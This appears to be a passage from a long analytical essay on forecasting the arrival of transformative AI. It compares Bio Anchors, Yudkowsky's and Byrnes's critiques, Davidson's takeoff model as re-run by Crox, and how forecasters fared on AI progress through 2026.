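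That is a fair reading, since Yudkowsky did say that deep learning might still be the leading method when AGI arrives, in which case AGI would have come before 2030. But the argument leaves out the possibility that deep learning could have stalled and its replacement could have taken forty years, which would have made 2050 too early. Yudkowsky thought a stall likely, so his early date depended on a replacement arriving quickly. Deep learning has not stalled since 2021, so that assumption remains untested. He seems to have been right that 2050 was too late, but because deep learning kept advancing, which he had considered less likely.

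Yudkowsky also came closer to the source of the report's error than his general argument suggests. Its least accurate assumption was the speed of algorithmic progress, which he had mocked as an adjustable parameter and tried to refute with his backtest. He concluded that no such parameter could describe the growth of knowledge, but a larger value would have been much more accurate.

Yudkowsky had said that a forecaster whose model really works as far out as 2050 should also be able to make bold predictions about the near future. Cotra's report made one about spending. As a commenter on Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, pointed out, it forecast billion-dollar training runs by 2025. Two years after the report, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest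 of 2050 only $300 million. Cotra's forecast was roughly right, while theirs was far too low. This is some evidence against the claim that the whole method is worthless, although the spending forecast doesn't depend on the anchors, which Yudkowsky objected to most.

In that 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky again separated his objection to Cotra's premises from his view of which way her estimate erred. He said that his long answer to her had been "You don't know, I don't know", that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on a direction of error, her timelines were too long. He thought it fair for someone who offers a best available estimate to demand a direction from a critic who calls it invalid, but he still regards "I don't know" as the better answer.

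Critics reply that Yudkowsky has given dates of his own. In 2017 he made a bet at even odds with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, which Astral Codex Ten described as not totally serious. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that getting from there to AGI would take surprisingly long. He added that parents conceiving a child then might have a fair chance of seeing it reach kindergarten. One critic interpreted this as a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone, and said it was not obvious that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. Their dates are for different events, since AI could transform the economy without killing anyone. But if both are treated as forecasts of transformative AI, Yudkowsky's 2030 will have been closer than Cotra's 2050 if it arrives before 2040.

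## Byrnes's argument that a brain-like method would need little compute

Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a better method than deep learning before long, but he said little about when. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models (LLMs) are the wrong kind of algorithm and that the right one, which nobody has discovered yet, will work more like a brain. He thinks one gaming PC would be enough to train it, and guesses that it is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

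Byrnes forecasts artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. He thinks LLMs will never become ASI, however much companies scale them up, and says he won't defend this belief in the essay. He thinks, for example, that they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. His claims about dates all depend on this premise. Someone who expects LLMs to do such things can accept his whole account of the brain and still expect ASI to come from the approach companies already use.

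### Why it would be cheap

Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence that a better method exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. Its design has to fit into the genome, and it can't have changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used the same brain to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which LLMs lack. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that the cortex was what LLMs lack, because it seems to do roughly the same kind of thing as the networks inside them. On that view, AGI will be an LLM with some extra parts.

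Byrnes's compute estimate comes from an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Joe Carlsmith's report, which estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and counts each as 1 to 100 FLOP. Byrnes prefers figures near the low end and treats 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of the number Cotra used, as a very conservative upper bound. He would lower the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. The analogy is good, but he admits that he has no justification for the figure of 100.

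Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second, could run a human-level AGI at human speed.

His estimate for training differs much more from Bio Anchors. A 20-year-old engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it does in one year of work. Karnofsky estimated the same ratio for AI at several hundred million, which Byrnes thinks was extrapolated from language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference and mostly just says that different algorithms are different. He takes the brain's ratio as his guide, and in 2025 he guessed that a brain-like method would need a thousandth of the training compute of 2022's LLMs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this comes to about 2 × 10^22. Cotra's three network anchors are ten to fifteen orders of magnitude higher.

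These numbers are rough. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips for a couple of weeks, which comes to about 10^22 FLOP. He also says that one gaming card might take "many months", but an RTX 4090 would take more than seven years to perform 2 × 10^22 operations. A factor of ten hardly matters here, since even 10^24 FLOP would be a small run by current standards.

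### One objection, two changes

A forecast that includes Byrnes's missing idea looks like this:

arrival = the later of (year someone finds the idea, year the compute is affordable) + time to develop it

Bio Anchors bases its forecast only on when enough compute becomes affordable, so a missing idea on its own could only delay the date. But Byrnes also thinks the method would need less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so nobody would have to wait for hardware. He estimates that developing the idea would take two years or less.

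This argument can make timelines longer or shorter, depending on the reader's earlier forecast. Cotra's median was 2052, so someone who accepts Byrnes's view that the timing depends on a new idea, rather than on more compute, will probably end up with an earlier date than hers. Someone who expected LLMs to become superintelligent by 2028 will end up with a later one. Byrnes tells people with long timelines that 2030 is not too soon to worry about, and people with short timelines that they can't confidently rule out a wait until 2050.

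Compute matters little once the idea is the bottleneck. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody finds the idea, the chance that nobody has found it after n years is 0.95^n, which falls below one half in the fourteenth year. The table shows the results for this and two other yearly chances.

| Yearly chance of finding the idea | Median wait | Found within 5 years | Found within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
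| 2% | 34 years | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 14 years | 23% | 72% |
| 10% | 7 years | 41% | 93% |

Even if Byrnes is badly wrong about compute, and the method needs 10^29 FLOP when companies can afford 10^26, the median forecast stays at 14 years. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by the missing factor of 1,000 in five years. An idea found in year two couldn't be used until year five, but one found in year fourteen could be used immediately. The only change to the forecast is that the 23% chance of arrival in the first five years all moves to year five.

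If compute grows fourfold a year, the method could need as much as 10^34 FLOP without hardware delaying the median. Growth that fast may not last for 14 years. But even if spending stopped rising and compute grew only because hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the limit would still be about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a million times Byrnes's figure. By comparison, lowering the yearly chance from 5% to 2% adds 20 years to the median.

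The constant yearly chance is a simplification, and Byrnes doesn't seem to believe in one. A constant chance can put at most about 54% of the probability between 5 and 25 years, which barely supports "probably". His range makes more sense if the chance starts low and rises, and he does say he is skeptical that anyone will get there within five years, given where the research is now.

### How sudden the rise would be

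Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, turning it into ASI will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes compares the method to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes little extra work. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like method wouldn't have that advantage, so by the time anyone noticed it, it would already have most of what it needed to become ASI.

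Needing little compute would make the change more sudden, since the chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs may already exist when the method is found. This overhang grows the longer the method takes to find. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes adds that training runs that need little compute would let researchers test changes much faster than they can with LLMs.

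Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1* that people will first find a worse version of the brain-like method, run it on huge clusters to make up for its inefficiency, and probably combine it with LLMs. He expects this to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also thinks that simple ideas can take a long time to develop. One could explain the core of a modern LLM in 30 pages, but getting from that core to today's models took many years. He estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman.

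Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, partly because Byrnes's 75% estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* applies to an AGI three years after people widely know how to build one, when they have had time to make it efficient. Byrnes's first listed way he could be wrong is that researchers will miss one of the brain's tricks and make up for it with brute force. He answers that people do most of their tinkering on small clusters, so a startup or a university group might find the method and get it to human level with the machines it has. He also expects most of the work on efficiency to happen while the method still looks irrelevant. Either could happen, but a group with a promising result would have strong reasons to try it on more chips.

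But this disagreement makes little difference to the forecast date, which depends almost entirely on when someone discovers the brain-like method. Greenblatt imagines an early version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the early version would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15 times as much as GPT-4. The biggest companies can afford a training run that large.

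### From "it exists" to "we will find it soon"

The cortex shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but estimating when people will discover one requires a separate premise about the speed of discovery. The cortex was equally good evidence of that possibility in 1956, when the founders of AI met at Dartmouth College. Byrnes himself notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced one that works.

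Byrnes gives two examples of fast progress, which support the sudden rise he predicts but are little evidence of how long it will take to begin. LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, but those five years were mostly spent developing an idea that Google researchers had published in 2017. Deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, and it took off around then largely because hardware and data had caught up with methods from the 1980s. Both cases show how quickly a field can move once it has the idea and the means to use it.

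To explain why nobody has found the method yet, Byrnes points out that wheeled suitcases were simple and valuable, and that people could have thought of them much earlier than they did. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize but no proof when he wrote in June 2025. He says the proof may just be hard to find, and might still look elegant in hindsight. These examples fairly answer people who think such a method would have turned up already. But they are also reasons to expect a long wait, because an idea that people have missed for decades could take decades more to find.

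One could try to estimate the rate of discovery from the record of failure, using a standard rule that puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without success. Seventy years of failure gives a yearly chance of 1.4%, and about 26% over the next 25 years. But far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and if the next five years contain as much research as the previous seventy, the same rule gives about 50% within five years. Most of that research goes into LLMs, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how much of it counts as searching for something else, which isn't clear.

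Two readers of *Foom & Doom 1* argued about this premise. The first said that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone has very short timelines. If LLMs fizzle out, this reader saw no compelling reason to expect something much better within 5 or 10 years, and noted that neuroscience is already an old field. The second replied that a training run the size of a human lifetime had recently become cheap, at about $200,000, and should cost about $30,000 in five years, which would let many more groups experiment at that scale. But the second reader thought such reasons alone justify no more than about a 25% chance within ten years. At a constant rate, a 25% chance within ten years is a little under 3% a year, with a median wait of 24 years, which is near the late end of Byrnes's range.

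This reply also makes compute relevant to the forecast again. If cheap chips help people find the idea, hardware affects the chance of finding it each year, even if the finished method needs very little compute. Byrnes thinks the search depends mostly on researchers who play with toy models and publish what they learn, which would make the effect small.

### Other dates for the missing idea

Many researchers agree with Byrnes that something is missing, but they disagree about how much. A group that Sarma and colleagues call paradigm shift advocates has some of the later forecasts and thinks AGI is plausible in the next few decades. It includes Yann LeCun, who wants AI to learn abstract representations of the world by observing it instead of predicting the next word, and Gary Marcus, who is more skeptical about how far deep learning can go. Unlike Byrnes, the group as a whole regards deep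 learning as a sound foundation that needs a lot of work beyond scaling.

Genewein and colleagues are closer to the early end. They report a fairly broad consensus that the standard recipe of training on human data, fine-tuning and longer thinking is not enough for AGI, which they define as AI that does at least as well as the median human on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Yet they say AGI may come within a decade or less. They can hold both views because they think large teams are already working on most of the missing pieces, such as better memory and the ability to keep learning after training. They call these evolutions of the present paradigm, and use "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, like a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising networks.

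The view that a basic idea is missing is therefore compatible with a date in the early 2030s or one several decades away. A forecaster can judge the timing of an evolution from how the work is going, but there is no work to look at for a shift of the kind Byrnes expects. Genewein and colleagues write that forecasts beyond such a shift are "quite vacuous", and they think its demands for compute, data and energy are as hard to predict as the shift itself. If they are right, Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is no better founded than his estimate of 5 to 25 years. This uncertainty widens the range of a forecast without favouring earlier or later dates.

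They make two guesses about how a shift would happen. First, it will probably come in response to a stall, when improving present methods no longer gets researchers further. A stall in LLMs would then raise the yearly chance of finding the new idea, which would offset part of the delay. Second, people may recognise a new paradigm only after somebody has scaled it up, which takes a lot of money and engineering, whereas Byrnes expects that a small group could get all the way to ASI almost unnoticed. They still don't dismiss ASI within the next decade or two, since scaling, groups of cooperating AIs or AI that improves itself might get there without a shift.

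### What language models did in 2026

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that we would find out "quite soon" whether LLMs would reach ASI. At the time, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who works with mathematics reported that OpenAI's o3 failed more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything nontrivial.

LLMs clearly did not stall in 2026. By late that year, AI had proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It had also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues list both results, along with a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs. Outside mathematics, they describe AI moving 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux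 kernel.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes wrote that LLMs get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, and that this naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. On a plain reading, a proof that no human had found before goes beyond that limit, so this result counts against his argument.

Byrnes has not changed his mind. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he discusses LLM results on the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, two other well-known problems. He says mathematicians who know the background can understand such a result quickly, using concepts they already have. He compares this to learning somebody's name, and contrasts it with the years a student spends getting from a first course in number theory to its most advanced parts, which human mathematicians built up over 200 years. AlphaZero built something comparable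 for chess and Go in 72-hour training runs, and he thinks LLMs are doing nothing of the kind.

Genewein and colleagues similarly doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work its way to general relativity. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in 2025 to test AI by whether it could derive general relativity from what Einstein knew. He thought AI clearly could not, and that "there's still something missing".

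LLMs may have a real limit here. Byrnes still believes there is a kind of "figuring things out" that they will never do, though he admits that it is tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that they won't invent technology centuries beyond ours and colonise the galaxy, but AI could fall far short of that and still be transformative. It would only have to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do now, most of which doesn't require inventing a new field. His example of the billion-dollar company is a better test, because it is concrete and much nearer.

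The results of 2026 should make a reader less sure that LLMs will fall short, which changes how Byrnes's argument affects a forecast. If LLMs have a 60% chance of producing transformative AI by 2040, and a brain-like method, at 5% a year, independently has a 51% chance, then the chance that at least one of them does so is about 80%. Only someone who rules out LLMs, as Byrnes does, should forecast 51%. For everyone else, a brain-like method is an additional route to transformative AI, so including it can only make the forecast earlier.

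LLMs may also help find the missing idea. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools only in the way that software libraries and search engines are. That is less plausible now that LLMs have begun to settle famous conjectures. If their help doubled the yearly chance of finding the idea from 5% to 10%, the median wait would fall from 14 years to 7.

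## Davidson's model re-run with faster algorithmic progress

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both doubt that scaling up present methods will be enough. Other critics accept Bio Anchors' assumption that it will be but dispute the numbers, and their corrections have brought the date forward by about two decades. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors at Open Philanthropy, which gave a median date of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer measurements into Davidson's model and got dates around 2030.

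### A model in which AI helps to build AI

Unlike Bio Anchors, Davidson's model lets AI contribute to its own development before anyone trains a transformative system. Davidson forecasts AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Because this threshold is higher than Cotra's, he multiplies her compute requirement from Bio Anchors by ten, which gives a central estimate of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

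He then adds a lower threshold, for AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. A task counts if businesses would profit from handing it to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year. He calls the difference in effective compute between the 20% and 100% thresholds the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

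The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two orders of magnitude. The gap is more than five if some tasks need training with feedback that comes only after a month, while the easiest 20% need feedback that comes after seconds.

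The simulation repeats the following steps until AI can do everything.

1. Work out the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Look up what share of cognitive tasks AI can do with that much effective compute.
3. Increase research and economic output to reflect the AI's help, which gives better algorithms, cheaper chips and more money for the next training run.

When AI takes over a share x of the tasks in a type of work, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). It can rise further because AIs do far more of their tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's guess about how strong this limit is, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, since automating 20% of research speeds it up by a factor of 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and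 automating three quarters by 4 to 64.

Investment also jumps once AI can do about 6% of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up". After that, the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

With Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with the work and about 5 if it does. The median over 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs is 3 years. He estimates that help from AI brings AGI forward by about six years compared with Bio Anchors, and that faster spending growth brings it forward by about two. He leaves out training data and delays in putting AI to use, either of which could make AGI arrive later.

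Davidson also considered letting a trained model think for longer, which can replace some of its training. This moves his best-guess date about another five years earlier, and is probably why the interactive version of the model gives about 2040 instead of 2043 or 2044. Crox started from 2040.

### Crox's two changes

Crox first replaced the growth rates. Epoch AI had found that the compute in leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together these make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, where the original model had about 2.5-fold. (Astral Codex Ten gives 10.7-fold for the measured rate, from 3.6-fold growth in compute and threefold progress in algorithms. It also gives 3.6-fold as the total that Cotra and Davidson expected, which looks like the compute figure repeated by mistake.)

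Davidson's model lets users set how fast research inputs grow, but not the rate of algorithmic progress that results. To get threefold progress, Crox had to make those inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, faster than anyone would estimate by counting researchers. He fitted the model to the measured result without explaining why algorithms had improved so fast.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He extrapolated from the AI of late 2024, whereas Cotra had started from the brain and evolution. He estimated that systems like OpenAI's o1 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's estimates imply that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five.

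| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The two changes together save about 11 years. This is less than the sum of what each saves alone, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

The lower requirement is much less certain than the faster growth. Crox's 2.5% figure relies on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which late-2024 models matched human researchers who had about four hours for a research engineering task. With more time, the humans improved faster than the models. These tests don't measure what share of a researcher's job AI could take over. Crox also noted that a researcher paid $500,000 a year might well spend $500 a month on AI tools, which would put the tools' value at about 1% of the job.

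The exact percentage matters less than the size of the gap. If late-2024 AI could automate only 1% of research tasks, the requirement would rise to about 5 × 10^32, a delay of about four months at 12-fold growth. Widening the gap by two orders of magnitude would add almost two years at that growth rate, and more if growth slowed. Crox no longer needed a biological estimate of the requirement, but he still relied on Davidson's guess at the gap, which measures how much harder the last tasks are than the first.

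### Slower growth and three scenarios

Growth of 12-fold a year can't last, because by about 2030 a single company would need to spend close to a trillion dollars on data centres. Crox therefore switched from the interactive model to a spreadsheet, in which growth slows from 2025 on, and worked out three scenarios.

| Scenario | AI research that 2024 systems could automate | Gap from 1% to 100%, in orders of magnitude | Yearly growth | Full automation |
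|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | No slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Compute slows from 4x to 2.5x, algorithms from 3x to 2.25x | 2027–28 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Compute slows from 4x to 1.5x, algorithms improve 1.5x throughout | 2035 |

The mean is 2030, about the same as a plain average of the three dates. People who quote Crox usually give this figure, but it is later than his central date because the conservative date is further from the centre than the aggressive one. He relied heavily on Epoch AI's measurements, even for the conservative scenario, which assumes algorithmic progress of only 1.5-fold a year because some critics thought Epoch AI had overestimated it.

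In the central scenario, AI's help with research has little effect until the final year or so. Crox estimates that without this help, full automation would come one or two years later, but still by 2030. Most of the difference from Bio Anchors therefore comes from how fast people were already improving AI rather than from AI improving itself.

### Two years of milestones

Crox's scenarios provide some of the early, testable and surprising predictions that a reviewer of Davidson's draft asked for in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer wanted people to be able to find out before AGI whether to trust the model.

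In the central scenario, AI could automate roughly 10% of AI research tasks at the end of 2025. Crox expected the leading companies' revenue to grow three- to tenfold during the year; OpenAI's roughly tripled and Anthropic's rose about ninefold. He thought Anthropic would probably reach AI Safety Level 3, the level at which its policy calls for stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied those safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. He was also right that the first useful agents would appear and would still fail in odd ways.

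In the aggressive scenario, AI would master nearly all the cognitive benchmarks from 2024 or earlier by about the end of 2025. One of them was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. The best score was 40% at that point and reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Crox had said that papers in which AI did most of the research would follow shortly. In mathematics, that happened in the autumn of 2026, when AI solved hundreds of important open problems. By these two measures, AI progress is less than a year behind the aggressive scenario.

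In the central scenario, by the end of 2026 AI would automate at least 20% of AI research tasks and write strong first drafts of academic papers, and most of society would start taking AGI seriously. In mathematics, AI has already gone well beyond first drafts. The scenario also had employers in certain industries making mass layoffs and attributing them directly to AI, but Todd finds no large effect on employment or GDP so far. The full automation by the end of 2026 in the aggressive scenario won't happen.

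Nobody has measured the share of AI research that AI can automate, so the central number in each scenario remains unchecked. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but assisting with a task is easier than taking it over. The results fit Crox's fast growth rate better than the original slow one. They are much weaker evidence on whether full automation takes 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because AI can pass every early milestone on schedule and still be far from automating the hardest tasks.

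### Where the slow estimate came from

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the deep learning boom. The best program of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Christiano told Cotra that an older survey of six other areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

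Cotra then lengthened the halving time, for two plausible reasons. First, researchers could work directly on image classification, which had a clear test, but not on reducing the compute needed for transformative AI, because nobody had built it. They would have to hope that improvements in classifiers or language models carried over. Second, transformative AI might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and motor control. She expected many readers to disagree with the adjustment, and some to shorten the halving time instead.

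Astral Codex Ten thinks the study itself misled Cotra. Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task, and is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019. If Astral Codex Ten is right, the study's estimate was already too low, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further but caused the smaller part of the error. The study's 16-month halving time means that algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, compared with 1.3-fold after her adjustment and threefold in Epoch AI's measurements.

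The earlier example, with nine orders of magnitude to cross from 2020, shows how much each part matters.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly progress in algorithms | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 1.3x (Cotra) | 23 |
| 1.9x | 1.7x (image classifiers, unadjusted) | 18 |
| 1.9x | 3x (Epoch AI) | 12 |
| 4x | 1.3x (Cotra) | 12 |
| 4x | 3x (Epoch AI) | 8 |

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to today's forecasts. The table supports this, but it also shows that correcting the growth of physical compute alone has just as large an effect. Alexander plays down physical compute because Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and chip prices, but they left out a third factor, which is that companies were also making training runs longer.

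One reader of Alexander's retrospective suspected that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's answer in advance, so that a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led her to change another input until the date looked reasonable again. The reader noted that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had little choice of estimate because no study was comparable to the one she used, and that rounding its result the other way would still have given a date that was too late. Nobody can rule out the reader's suspicion, but it would apply equally to the forecasters who now get 2030.

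In his 2023 report, Davidson noted that most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he kept Cotra's two and a half years as a conservative assumption. He wrote that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Crox's faster growth, which also includes physical compute, brought it forward by a little more than that.

### Critics who came close

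The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors rested almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. If chips keep getting cheaper forever, somebody can eventually afford any training run, even a re-run of evolution. This objection implies longer timelines, since the largest runs would stop getting cheaper if Moore's law failed. Alexander answers that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption doesn't affect the forecast.

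nostalgebraist also questioned, in passing, how far to trust a forecast of algorithmic progress based on one paper about image classifiers. This was the estimate that turned out to be wrong. But nostalgebraist only advised readers to trust the numbers less, and didn't say that progress would be faster. Following that advice would have widened the forecast in both directions, while giving more weight to the main objection would have moved it in the wrong direction, towards later dates.

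Marius Hobbhahn (2022) argued for shorter timelines in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He estimated that algorithmic progress halves compute requirements every 1.3 to 1.6 years, while Cotra had estimated 2 to 3.5 years. He had two more years of data than she did, and his estimate is about the same as the unadjusted one for image classifiers. It was still too slow, because threefold progress a year means halving in under eight months, and even his aggressive setting was about one year.

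Like Barnett, Hobbhahn criticized Cotra for entering the trends as single numbers. Alexander thinks that a distribution for each trend would have allowed a formal test of which inputs mattered most, and that the test would have identified algorithmic progress. Distributions would also have given more weight to very early dates. Cotra's model put less than a 10% chance on a date as early as today's median.

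Only one of Hobbhahn's disagreements with Cotra made timelines longer. He expected the price of computation to fall more slowly than she did. In December 2023 he added a note that he was probably wrong about this, because hardware had improved faster after accounting for changes in numerical precision and chip design.

### Why a harder last task can mean earlier AGI

Some changes to Davidson's model move the AGI date in the opposite direction from what most people would guess. One is narrowing the gap between the compute needed for AI to do 20% of tasks and the compute needed for AGI. Suppose AGI takes 10^36 FLOP. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. If the gap is two, AI reaches 20% at 10^34 FLOP, so it starts to help with research much later, and AGI arrives later too. The reviewer of Davidson's draft found this so counterintuitive that they asked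 him to point it out wherever it came up.

Yet Crox widened the gap in his conservative scenario to make AGI later, and narrowed it in his aggressive scenario to make AGI earlier. Each is right about his own calculation. Davidson holds the requirement for AGI fixed, so widening the gap makes useful AI come sooner, while Crox holds the abilities of present AI fixed, so it raises the compute that AGI needs.

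A critic might say, for example, that the last few tasks will be far harder to automate than the rest. In 2023, a forecaster who trusted the biological anchors could have taken this as a reason to expect AGI earlier. But people now know much more about what AI can do than about how much computation evolution performed, so it makes more sense to hold AI's present abilities fixed, as Crox did. With those fixed, the criticism implies that AGI will arrive later.

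A formula in the model's code produces another odd result. If R is the requirement for AGI and G is the gap, AI can do 20% of tasks at R/G and 5% at R/G^1.36. Raising R from 10^36 to 10^39 and G from 10^4 to 10^7 makes full automation harder and leaves the 20% threshold at 10^32, but it lowers the 5% threshold from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29. Investors therefore start scaling up their spending about two and a half years sooner, although nothing has made the easy tasks easier.

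Davidson chose this curve partly for convenience. Rewriting the code to keep the lower thresholds fixed stops the early milestones from moving. Their movement therefore comes from the formula and isn't evidence about AI, whereas the effect of a wider gap has a real cause, which is earlier help with research.

That cause may still not operate, because the model's inputs may not be independent. If the gap is wide because some tasks are hard, those tasks may also hold up research that AI has only partly automated. With the requirement for AGI unchanged, Davidson's model gives a later date if the gap widens to seven orders of magnitude, the remaining human tasks become a tighter bottleneck and longer thinking can't substitute for training.

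The reviewer expected AGI sooner than Davidson did, because some new trick might suddenly take language models most of the way there, and a model of steady efficiency gains can't represent that. But they thought that if progress did follow a model like Davidson's, going from 20% to 100% could take longer than he estimated, because he had treated several minimum estimates of the gap as best guesses.

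### Eighteen months of forecasts

Underestimates like Cotra's continued after Crox's re-run. In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. When they predicted something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

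Todd was more bullish than most. In August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI passed that a year early. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

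In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, Epoch AI considers the median forecasts from one survey mostly good, with the exception of Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low by 20 percentage points on Cybench and by about 13 on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use.

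Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread what a steady trend implies for a low score. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to expect 10% to rise only to 12%.

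Both reasons concern the growth rate, as do most of these misses. AI improved more in a given number of months than the forecasters predicted. In a compute-based forecast, faster growth shortens the whole remaining wait, as it did in Crox's re-run. The revenue figures are relevant to one part of the growth rate, spending on compute, because companies that earn more can spend more.

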